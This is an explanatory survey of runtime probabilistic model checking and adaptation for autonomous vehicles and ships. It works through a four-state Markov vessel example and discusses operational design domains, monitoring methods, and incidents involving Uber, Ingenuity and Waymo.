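# Runtime adaptation of probabilistic models and formal guarantees for autonomous systems in unanticipated situations

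## Markov models, probabilistic guarantees and the adaptation loop

An autonomous system, such as a self-steering ship, a delivery drone or a driverless car, chooses its own actions with little or no human help. Before it enters service, its engineers write down the conditions under which it should work safely, called its operational design domain (ODD), and check the design against a mathematical model of those conditions. Many of these models include chance, so the check often gives a probability. For instance, engineers might prove that a vessel comes too close to other traffic on at most 3% of its voyages.

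That proof concerns the model, but traffic at sea can be heavier than the engineers assumed, or a kind of craft can appear that the model doesn't include. Since 2009 researchers have built systems that correct their own model during operation, repeat the proof on the corrected version and change their behaviour when the proof fails. These systems draw on two older fields, using probabilistic model checking for the proofs and self-adaptive software for the loop that acts on them.

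### A vessel with four states

Many of the proofs concern Markov chains. A Markov chain consists of a set of states, including a starting state, and the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. The probabilities leaving a state add up to 1 and don't depend on how the system reached that state. Computer scientists also attach labels to the states, such as "safe distance lost", so that requirements can refer to them.

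A small invented example shows how this works. A vessel is under way in clear water (C). In each step from C, it arrives at its port (A) with probability 0.2, comes near other traffic (N) with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays in C. From N, it loses its safe distance (X) with probability p, which its engineers estimate to be 0.05, and otherwise returns to C. Both A and X end the voyage and are absorbing states, meaning that each transitions to itself with probability 1.

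| From | to C | to N | to A | to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, clear water | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| N, near traffic | 1 − p | 0 | 0 | p |
| A, arrival | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X, safe distance lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship that must keep clear of two types of crewed vessel. In the paper's Markov chain, each ordinary state is a situation, meaning one combination of the conditions the system distinguishes. In the motivating example, these conditions are the densities of type A and type B vessels (each none, low or high) and the shortest time to collision (short or long), which makes at most 18 situations. Failures are additional, absorbing states, and the transition probabilities come from test data.

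### The failure probability, step by step

The quantity of interest is a reachability probability: the chance that the chain ever enters a given state, here X, however long that takes. Write x_C for the chance of ending in X from clear water and x_N for the chance from near traffic. From A the chance is 0, and from X it is 1. Looking one step ahead from C and from N gives two equations:

```
x_C = 0.7·x_C + 0.1·x_N + 0.2·0
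x_N = p·1 + (1 − p)·x_C
```

Subtracting 0.7·x_C from both sides of the top line leaves 0.3·x_C = 0.1·x_N, so x_N = 3·x_C. Putting that into the bottom line gives 3·x_C = p + (1 − p)·x_C. Collecting the terms in x_C on the left gives (2 + p)·x_C = p, and therefore

```
x_C = p / (2 + p)
```

With p = 0.05 this is 0.05/2.05, or exactly 1/41, about 0.024.

The standard matrix method, which Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi use in *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, gives the same failure probability and explains the formula better. It first computes the expected number of visits to each non-absorbing state before the chain ends. For the vessel, the expected number of visits to N is 1/(2 + p), or about 0.49. The vessel therefore comes near traffic about once every two voyages on average, and each encounter carries a risk p. Multiplying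 the expected number of visits by p gives the failure probability. As a rule of thumb, an extra percentage point on p adds about half a percentage point to the risk of the voyage.

The failure probability depends on the starting state. From N it is 3/41, or about 0.073, three times as high as when the vessel sets out. A guarantee of "at most 0.03" that holds at the outset therefore fails once the vessel is near traffic, even though the model is the same. To handle this, Vázquez and colleagues build one Markov chain per situation, identical except for the starting state, and check the one that matches the vessel's current situation.

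### Writing the requirement down

A model checker needs the requirement in a formal language. For Markov chains the usual choice is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which the vessel's requirement reads

```
P≤0.03 [ F X ]
```

The F stands for "eventually", and the formula is true in a state if the probability of eventually reaching X from there is at most 0.03. It is true in C, because 1/41 is below 0.03. The condition p/(2 + p) ≤ 0.03 rearranges to 0.97·p ≤ 0.06, so it holds as long as p is at most 6/97, about 0.062. The engineers assumed that one in twenty encounters goes wrong, and the requirement fails if the rate exceeds about one in sixteen. This margin is so thin that a few dozen recorded encounters would not be enough to distinguish the two rates.

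Besides F, PCTL has an "until" operator, which expresses that one condition holds until another becomes true. Filieri and colleagues use it to require that at least 80% of a web application's requests succeed without touching the database or the file server. A step limit turns "eventually" into "within k steps". An extension with costs or rewards covers averages, such as energy used or time taken. For example, the vessel's voyage lasts about 5.4 steps on average.

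The logic allows arbitrarily weak requirements. In their simplified ship study, Vázquez and colleagues require that the probability of a near collision within the next 50 situations stay below 0.95. A ship can provably meet this requirement and still be very likely to have a near collision. They presumably chose the bound to exercise the method, but readers can learn little from the word "guaranteed" without the bound, the time horizon and the starting state.

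### Decisions, and what model checkers compute

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. In each state the system chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next step. If the vessel near traffic could either hold its course or slow down, the row for N in the table would become two rows, one per action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the controller is the part of the system that carries it out. Fixing the policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain, because no choices remain.

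An MDP's failure probability therefore depends on the policy, with a lowest and a highest value over all policies. To find the lowest for the vessel, the equation for N would take the smaller of two right-hand sides, one for each action. The actions that attain the minimum form the best policy. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) describe how the use of MDPs has changed. Early work verified fixed designs such as randomised algorithms, where the aim was to find the worst case over all schedulings. In recent years researchers have increasingly used MDPs to derive a controller from the requirement, most visibly in robotics.

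PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset are the main general-purpose tools. Each takes a model and a formula and returns either a yes or no, or a probability. Gerasimou (2016) explains in *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems* that graph algorithms establish which states can reach the target, and numerical methods then compute the probabilities. For an unbounded "eventually" or "until" on a Markov chain, the tool solves a system of linear equations of the same kind as the vessel's two. For a limit of k steps, it multiplies a matrix and a vector k times. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that the tools offer several solution methods, which trade accuracy against computing time. Statistical model checking simulates many runs and gives an estimate with a statistical guarantee, which is a weaker result than an exact solution.

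Model size is a persistent problem. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, a number that grows exponentially with n. Gerasimou cites a simple cloud service with four servers, two web-application instances and two database instances, whose full model has 176 trillion states. Regular structure makes large models easier to analyse, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that handled several models with more than ten billion states each. But that analysis was done at design time, so no vessel had to wait for the result.

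### A theorem about the model

The figure 1/41 follows from the table by arithmetic, and no voyage can refute it. Voyages can only count against the table. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, put the relation in a form that they take from requirements engineering:

```
S, D ⊨ R
```

S is the specification (what the designers make the system do), D is the domain assumptions (how the surroundings behave), and R is the requirements. The formula means that R holds whenever S and D both hold. For the vessel, R is the bound of 0.03, S is the way the controller steers, and D covers the traffic. The table mixes S and D, because the 0.05 depends both on how other ships move and on how the vessel manoeuvres near them.

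If D is false, the proof is still valid, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the vessel, so the engineers lose their reason to believe R. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues go further and expect that software whose assumptions fail will most likely miss its requirements too. That seems too strong as a general rule. If the true value of p is 0.04, for example, the assumption is false but the vessel is safer than the proof implied.

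The table can be wrong in several ways, some easier to repair than others. First, a number may be wrong. If p is really 0.07, the failure probability is 0.07/2.07, about 0.034, which violates the requirement. Measuring p again fixes the model.

The Markov property can also fail. Traffic bunches near harbour mouths, so a vessel that has just left one encounter may well be heading into the next. Suppose that after its first encounter the vessel meets traffic with probability 0.3 per step instead of 0.1, while the probability of arrival stays at 0.2. The failure probability at the start of the voyage is then about 0.039, which is over the limit even though p is still 0.05. Splitting C into two states, before and after a first encounter, fixes this. Filieri and colleagues accept Markov chains where the property holds "with some tolerable approximation", and point to tests for it. The tolerable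 approximation depends on the margin, which is small for this vessel.

The table may also be incomplete. It has no row for an engine failure, and re-measuring p cannot add one.

According to Gerasimou, a system that acts on an inaccurate model can reach wrong verdicts on whether its requirements hold, make wrong decisions, and adapt late or unnecessarily. More generally, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues write in the workshop report *Assured Autonomy* (2020) that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and they ask engineers to state explicitly what the outcome does and does not guarantee.

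### The monitor, analyse, plan, execute loop

The adaptation loop comes from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), in which two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess, argued that computer installations were becoming too complex for people to configure and repair by hand and would have to manage themselves. In their design, an "autonomic manager" controls an ordinary component, such as a database or a server, by repeating four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge. Later authors shortened this to MAPE-K, and it has become the standard model of a self-adaptive system.

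On the vessel the cycle could run as follows.

- **Monitor.** Sensors record each encounter with traffic and how it ended. Since a loss of safe distance ends the voyage in this model, a useful estimate of p needs records from many voyages, or from a fleet.
- **Analyse.** Suppose the records put p at 0.07. The manager evaluates p/(2 + p), gets 0.034, compares it with 0.03 and finds a violation.
- **Plan.** The manager looks for a change, such as a lower speed near traffic, under which the model meets the requirement again.
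- **Execute.** The controller adopts the change.

The knowledge store holds the table, the requirement and the record of events. The loop itself does not require proofs. Kephart and Chess had in mind rules, objectives and regression tests, and a manager could analyse and plan using heuristics.

### Verification moves into the loop

Until the late 2000s, engineers used probabilistic model checkers mainly before deployment. If the environment changed later, developers revised the software, checked it again and redeployed it. Two papers at the same software engineering conference in May 2009 moved the check into the running system.

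Calinescu and Kwiatkowska, in *Using Quantitative Analysis to Implement Autonomic IT Systems*, placed PRISM inside the autonomic manager, with a Markov chain as the manager's knowledge. In one case, the manager adjusted the probability that a simulated disk drive would go to sleep when idle to save power. Every ten seconds it read the current workload, had PRISM compute the expected power use and queue length for probabilities between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05, and adopted the one with the best trade-off. This used 1.5% to 2.5% of a desktop processor's time. Across a broad range of trade-offs, the drive did better than under two standard power-saving rules, even with those rules tuned to their best values; where power hardly counted, all three performed about equally. The other case, allocating servers in a data centre, needed up to 30 seconds per decision, which Calinescu and Kwiatkowska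 found acceptable because preparing a server for a new task takes much longer.

In *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation*, Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues (2009) observed that the estimates in a design-time model are seldom correct and may go out of date. They therefore kept the model in use while the system ran, corrected its probabilities from operating data with Bayesian estimation, and checked the updated model for violations.

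The two lines of work soon joined. *Dynamic QoS Management and Optimisation in Service-Based Systems* (2011) introduced QoSMOS, a framework in which one tool updates the model, PRISM analyses it and another tool selects the new configuration. Its test case was a remote medical assistance service. By 2012 Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues were calling the whole approach quantitative verification at runtime; Gerasimou and others call it runtime quantitative verification.

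The 2012 article also uses the medical service to show that such a system can predict violations of its requirements. One requirement limits how often an alarm fails after an abnormal analysis result. Patients can also trigger this alarm by pressing a button. If the alarm fails when a patient does so, the manager raises its estimate of the alarm's failure rate, and the updated model may then violate the requirement before any alarm has failed after an abnormal result. The article calls this a predicted violation, as opposed to a detected one. The prediction works because the model uses the same failure rate for both triggers, and it would be misleading if the alarm failed for a reason specific to the button.

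Their larger claim is that verification inside the loop provides "irrefutable proof" that the reconfigured software complies with its requirements. This is true of the updated model, but its failure rates are estimated from a limited number of observations, and errors in those estimates carry over into the proof.

Gerasimou's underwater vehicle provides an example of the complete cycle on a machine more like the vessel. The vehicle carries several sensors that measure the same property of the water. Its requirements include at least 300 sufficiently accurate measurements and at most 400 joules of sensor energy per 100 metres travelled. The manager can set the vehicle's speed and switch sensors on or off, but it can only observe the rate at which each sensor works. Going faster makes each measurement less reliable. When a sensor's rate changes, the manager updates the model with the new value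 and verifies the requirements for a range of speeds and sensor combinations. It then discards every configuration that violates a requirement and picks the remaining one that scores best on speed and energy.

Runtime verification is worthwhile only where engineers cannot foresee every change. Where they can, as Gerasimou concedes, they could compute the right response to each change in advance and store the answers in a table. Because runtime verification takes time, he excludes systems with hard real-time deadlines and those that must re-verify several times a second. He also normally assumes that the system has a simple, safe configuration to fall back on if the search finds nothing in time. A vessel with minutes to spare fits these limits better than a car in city traffic. Faster re-verification methods have since eased the time problem for some kinds of model.

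### What can change

The relation S, D ⊨ R has three parts, and once the system is in operation each of them can move.

The model changes when the evidence about the surroundings changes. A parameter change alters the probabilities but not the states or possible transitions, as when p goes from 0.05 to 0.07. In a structural change, the real system has a state, transition or action that the model lacks, such as the engine failure. Engineers who do not trust a single value for p can instead give a range, which makes the table an interval model.

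The controller changes when the requirement no longer holds on the corrected model. The 0.05 depends partly on how the vessel steers, and at that point every recorded encounter took place under the old controller. A slower approach to traffic should lower p, but the size of the reduction must at first be estimated by simulation or judgement, so the first proof after a change of controller may rest on weaker evidence than the one it replaces.

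The requirement can change too. Filieri and colleagues set this possibility aside, while Calinescu and Kwiatkowska let users alter the objectives of a running system. This is sometimes appropriate. For example, the owner of a disk drive may care more about power use today than yesterday. Changes to safety requirements call for more suspicion. With p at 0.07, the vessel fails to meet the bound of 0.03. Raising the bound to 0.04 makes the proof succeed again but doesn't prevent any loss of safe distance.

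## What counts as an unanticipated situation, and what systems do in one

For a vehicle, the ODD sets out much of D, the engineers' assumptions about the surroundings. The term comes from road traffic. SAE J3016, a widely used classification of automated driving, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", which can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition alongside a second standard, ISO 34503, which sorts the conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements. ISO 34503 also requires that, at the border of the ODD, the system either hands over to a person who is ready to drive or begins a manoeuvre that ends in a stop.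 The related concept for ships, the operational envelope, also covers what the human operators and the fallbacks can do.

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) gives a small operational design domain (ODD) that a computer can check. A parking assistant is allowed to operate where the parking area is more than 12 metres long and on a curve, but not where water or snow covers the surface and the area is also on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. In the paper's example, the area is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder, so a logic solver finds that it lies outside the ODD. Snow alone would not have excluded it. A shopping trolley standing in the way would not have excluded it either, because this ODD has no attribute for objects.

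Adding attributes helps, but no list of them will be complete. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes real traffic as an open context, an environment that engineers cannot fully specify at design time because it is too complex or unpredictable, or because it changes.

### Four cases

Suppose the ODD of the four-state vessel requires visibility of at least one nautical mile and covers traffic made up of ferries and fishing boats. Reality can then differ from the engineers' plans in four ways.

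| Case | Example on the vessel | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen condition outside the ODD | Fog cuts visibility to half a mile | The engineers never meant the table for fog |
| Condition inside the ODD that the data or model misses | Fishing boats tow wide nets at dusk, and no test included this | The estimate p = 0.05 comes from other kinds of encounter |
| Parameter change | In the holiday season, the chance of coming near traffic rises from 0.1 to 0.15 per step | Same states and transitions, but the failure probability rises from 0.024 to 0.036 |
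| Structural change | The engine fails and the vessel drifts | The table has no state for drifting |

Holiday traffic causes a violation of the 0.03 bound once it raises the chance of coming near traffic above about 0.124 per step, which is only a quarter more than the engineers assumed.

The cases overlap because some are defined by whether anyone had planned for the condition, judged from the ODD and the test data, and others by what kind of correction the model needs. Fog, for example, is outside the ODD, and it is also a parameter change if it only makes encounters riskier.

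Whether a change is structural also depends on how specific the model's categories are. In the four-state table, an unfamiliar kind of craft counts as more traffic and affects p. The ship model of Vázquez and colleagues counts type A and type B vessels separately, so it cannot represent a third type.

### The world, the ODD and the learned model

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) represents the problem as nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything a system could meet in the world. W contains C, the operational design domain (ODD). C contains M, the part the learned model covers, and M has gaps, labelled B.

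Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images may lie in C but outside M. A sign belongs to B if the detector failed to learn it because the developers tuned training for the best overall score. More data should help with the rare sign, but the sign in B probably needs a different model or training process.

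Hodge and colleagues warn that safety guarantees may not hold outside C. The area between C and M deserves at least as much attention, because the system is allowed to operate there and no check against the ODD will stop it.

Some conditions are hard to classify, such as a ferry of a familiar type that travels much faster than any ferry in the tests. Vázquez and colleagues count raised vessel speed as an event outside the ODD, but the ODD in their motivating example has no attribute for speed. A fast type A vessel still matches one of the situations listed there, so under that ODD it is inside C and outside M. Their case study, however, includes velocity in its description of each vessel type, which would put the same vessel outside C. They simulate such events by randomly perturbing the transition probabilities, which amounts to a parameter change.

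The wording of the vessel's ODD also determines whether it covers an object of no known class, such as a half-submerged container. The ODD names ferries and fishing boats, so the container is outside it. If the engineers had written "coastal waters in good visibility" instead, the container would be inside. Anything new falls outside an ODD that lists what is allowed and inside one that lists only exclusions.

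The container's effect on the model depends on whether the sensors detect it. If they do, and the controller treats it as one more boat, it affects p. If they miss it, the vessel can go straight from clear water to a loss of safe distance, a transition that has probability 0 in the table. The undetected container is therefore a structural change, because it enlarges the support, the set of transitions with a probability above zero. If this transition had a probability of only 0.002 per step, the failure probability would rise to about 0.034, with p still at 0.05.

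Hodge and colleagues also report that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, distinguish changes in what a system observes, such as nightfall, from changes in how it behaves, such as a car's handling on worn tyres. Worn tyres require new transition probabilities. Darkness or glare may leave every probability in the table correct but cause the vessel to misjudge which state it is in. If it is near traffic but judges that it is in clear water, it will calculate a risk of 0.024 instead of 0.073.

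### Noticed and unnoticed exits

Brettin and colleagues describe three things that can happen when an automated car reaches the border of its ODD. It can hand over to a remote operator as planned. It can detect the border and start its fallback while still inside the ODD, where its designers have made sure the fallback works. Or it can fail to detect the border and drive on.

A car that keeps driving outside its operational design domain (ODD) may have no trouble. For example, it can cope with heavier rain than its ODD allows and return to the ODD without anyone noticing. If the ODD limits humidity to 90% and the humidity hovers around that value, the car may leave and re-enter the ODD many times.

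The danger arises when something else fails, such as a sensor. Inside the ODD, the car would then stop in a way its designers had planned, but nobody has shown that it can do so outside the ODD. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state, in which a successful stop may be a matter of luck. "Undefined" here means that the software will still act, but no requirement or test covers what it does.

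Either kind of exit makes D false, but an adaptation loop can respond only to what its monitor detects. If the monitor misses an exit, the vessel's manager keeps checking the old table and gets 1/41 every time. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be unable to detect such conditions, which is why detection methods are a separate research field.

### Stopping or asking for help

The usual fallback is a minimal risk manoeuvre. It ends in what SAE J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. German law requires a driverless car to recognise the limits of its operating range and enter such a state when it reaches them, so a car cannot comply if it fails to detect a limit.

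The car can instead ask a person for help. In remote assistance, a human elsewhere gives the car information or advice while it continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the human steers and brakes in real time. Companies often present this help as a way to extend the ODD, for example to include a construction site that the car cannot manage alone.

Brettin and colleagues point out that, under this plan, a car that loses its connection halfway through the site has to stop by itself in conditions it was not designed for. They therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the car can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, using a subsystem built for that purpose. Because this subsystem also has limits, remote operation can no longer take the car everywhere.

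### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber's test car was inside its operational design domain (ODD). Uber limited testing in the area to non-highway routes it had mapped, at speeds up to 45 mph. It allowed testing by day or night and in most weather, except heavy rain and snow. The road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

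The designers had not considered people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, and discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It treated objects classed as "other" as stationary. Unless it kept classifying a person as a pedestrian, it could not predict that she would cross in the middle of a block.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it lost her tracking history and predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. A rule intended to limit false alarms then delayed braking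 for another second. After that, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. It was still about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and at that speed it needed a little over 40 metres to stop within the braking limits its designers had set. The model missed a condition inside the ODD. This case resembles region B more than a shortage of data, because the gap came from how Uber had built the software. In a Markov model, the designers would have to change the structure by adding a state for a person crossing mid-block.

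Uber's fallback was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when braking can only soften the impact.

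### A helicopter over bare sand

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built the Ingenuity helicopter for up to five flights on Mars, but it made 72 in almost three years. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that Ingenuity navigated by tracking ground features with a downward-facing camera, and that its designers had assumed flat, pebbly terrain. By January 2024, the helicopter had reached a region of steep sand ripples with few features to track.

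Ingenuity's last flight, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent after 19 seconds. About 20 seconds after take-off, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. JPL thinks Ingenuity most likely then landed on a slope while moving sideways too fast, tipped, and broke all four rotor blades. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, blamed the bland terrain, "possibly in combination with high local slopes", according to SpaceNews.

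Flat, textured ground was in effect Ingenuity's ODD, though JPL does not use the term, and bare sand was a foreseeable condition outside it. A rough landing over similar terrain four weeks earlier, recorded in NASA's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70*, had been a warning.

Detecting the problem once the helicopter was in the air could not have helped much. The only fallback was to land, and a safe landing depended on velocity estimates that the navigation system could no longer supply.

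### A city without traffic lights

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these confirmations early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December 2025, a much larger power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco.

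Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of an intersection. In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At around 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

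The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The filing doesn't count stops at dark signals separately, so it is unclear how many cars were waiting for a reply.

Each car had met a condition that its designers had foreseen and, for the most part, handled well. The rate of requests across the fleet had changed, which makes this a parameter change. In a small outage, few cars send requests at once and each gets a quick answer, but in a large one, a car's waiting time depends on how many others are already in the queue. A model of a single car with a fixed waiting time would not have included this effect, even if its other parameters were all correct.

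Waymo's repair included an internal alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often. The second change was structural because it made "blackout" a condition that the cars can distinguish.

### Recalls in 2026

Waymo's expansion to 15 US cities keeps putting its cars in situations for which they have no scripted response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 of the cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites. If Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) excludes closed roads, the cars left it without detecting that they had; if it includes them, the software failed to handle a situation within it.

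Stopped school buses are an easier case to classify because they are common and foreseeable on city streets. Waymo cars still drove past buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin, which points to a gap inside the ODD. Waymo said it had fully deployed corrective software by 17 November 2025, and a formal recall followed in December.

On 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 and cites the regulator's statement that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Chen (2026) covers the same inquiry in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. The regulator's statement shows that the problem persisted after Waymo changed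 the software, but it does not settle whether the fix reduced the rate of incidents, because the fleet was growing.

### When stopping is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe. Brettin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some of them simulated a car that loses its remote connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. A manoeuvre has to take the surroundings into account to minimise risk.

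The stopped cars in San Francisco also affected people outside them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo admitted to the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Emergency crews moved two of the cars by hand. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo and city officials agreed at a city hearing that removing disabled cars relies too heavily on first responders. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars blocking the streets after an earthquake or during a fire.

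Some places are unsuitable for any stop. On 17 November 2026, a Waymo car became stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* reports that the car reversed through the gate arm to get clear while the crossing gates were down and the warning lights were flashing. It broke the arm, but no collision with a train was reported. Driving through a lowered gate is normally a serious error, but here it was probably better than staying on the tracks.

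It is easy to leave this risk out of a model. The simplest way to represent a stop is as an absorbing state from which no failure can follow, as Vázquez and colleagues do when they block off a critical situation. Suppose the four-state vessel stops for good the first time it comes near traffic, which happens on one voyage in three. Modelled this way, its failure probability is 0, although a third of the voyages never reach port. If another ship comes too close to the stopped vessel with probability q, the failure probability is instead q/3, which meets the bound of 0.03 only if q is at most 0.09. Stopping is safer than sailing on only if q is below 3/41, or about 0.073, which is the vessel's risk of failure if it continues from near traffic.

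## Detecting that the model no longer fits

Self-adaptive systems typically respond to a change only after a requirement has been violated, as Fang, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) note in *PRESTO*. Monitoring the assumptions behind the requirement can give an earlier warning, and engineers use three checks for this. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether current conditions are within those the system was designed for. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input, such as a camera image, resembles the data used to train the software that interprets it. Change-point detection checks whether the system's transitions still match the probabilities in its model.

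These checks can give different results. Half a mile of visibility puts the vessel outside its operational design domain (ODD), even if its camera software was trained on foggy images and its encounters go no worse than usual. Holiday traffic leaves the vessel inside its ODD and its camera images similar to the training data, and changes only how often the vessel comes near other ships.

### Checking conditions against the ODD

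Engineers often write an ODD as structured text that people can read but a logic solver can't. VeriODD, a tool by Rafie and colleagues, translates each block of the ODD into a formula that is either true or false, and the present conditions into a list of facts, such as "length = 13". It adds the requirement that the ODD's top-level formula be true and passes everything to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying all the statements at once. Z3 returns "satisfiable" if the conditions fit the ODD and "unsatisfiable" if they don't. Without the list of facts, the same check shows whether the ODD contradicts itself.

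Rafie and colleagues timed the tool on up to 5,000 sets of conditions, with ODDs of 6 and 1,000 variables. Total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of sets.

A missing reading can hide the fact that the vessel has left its ODD. If the visibility meter breaks and its reading drops out of the list, the solver can fill in any value, such as five miles, and will return "satisfiable" even in thick fog. A safer monitor also checks whether any value of the missing reading would put the vessel outside the ODD. The conditions are certain to be inside the ODD only if the solver finds no such value.

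The ODD must also refer to things that sensors can measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) divides fog into five grades by visibility for a valet-parking system, the densest being under 60 metres. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, keeping an ODD consistent when development and assessment teams use different formats.

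### Comparing inputs with the training data

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike those in the training data. Hodge and colleagues describe a common cause of such inputs, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. This happens, for example, when a vision system trained on daytime images is used at night. Faults can have the same effect, as when a lens blurs or a program that expects Celsius receives Fahrenheit.

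A standard detection method reduces each image to a few numbers, called features, and measures how far they lie from the training average. The measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for features that normally vary together. Suppose the vessel's camera software uses brightness and contrast, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8. For brightness a and contrast b, the squared distance is

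```
d² = (a² − 1.6·a·b + b²) / 0.36
```

An image with a = 1.5 and b = 1.5 has a distance of about 1.6. Sea fog in sunlight might produce a bright, low-contrast image with a = 1.5 and b = −1.5, which has a distance of about 4.7. Neither feature value is unusual alone, but the combination is, because bright images in the training set nearly always had high contrast too. If the features follow a normal distribution, 99% of familiar images have a distance below about 3.0, so an alarm set at that level would catch the foggy image.

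It would also flag 1% of familiar images. At ten images a second, that means a false alarm every ten seconds on average, so a usable monitor has to require several unusual images in a row before it raises an alarm.

An unusual image isn't necessarily dangerous, because the software may still interpret it correctly, and the software can also fail on an image that looks ordinary. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) point out that it is hard to tell how much an unfamiliar picture of a stop sign weakens a proof that a car won't collide. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) reduces this difficulty by stating requirements directly in terms of learned features, such as the requirement that a robot gripper not drop an object before reaching the deposit box.

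### The cumulative-sum test on the vessel

Suppose that p, the chance of losing safe distance near traffic, jumps from 0.05 to 0.15. The failure probability of a voyage then rises from 0.024 to about 0.070. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, detects such a jump by keeping a running score:

```
after a failure:       score + ln(0.15/0.05)          = score + 1.099
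after a safe passage:  max(0, score + ln(0.85/0.95))  = max(0, score − 0.111)
```

A failure is three times as likely at the new rate as at the old one, so it adds ln 3 to the score. A safe passage is slightly less likely at the new rate, so it subtracts a little. About ten safe passages cancel one failure. The score carries over from one voyage to the next, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold, here 7.

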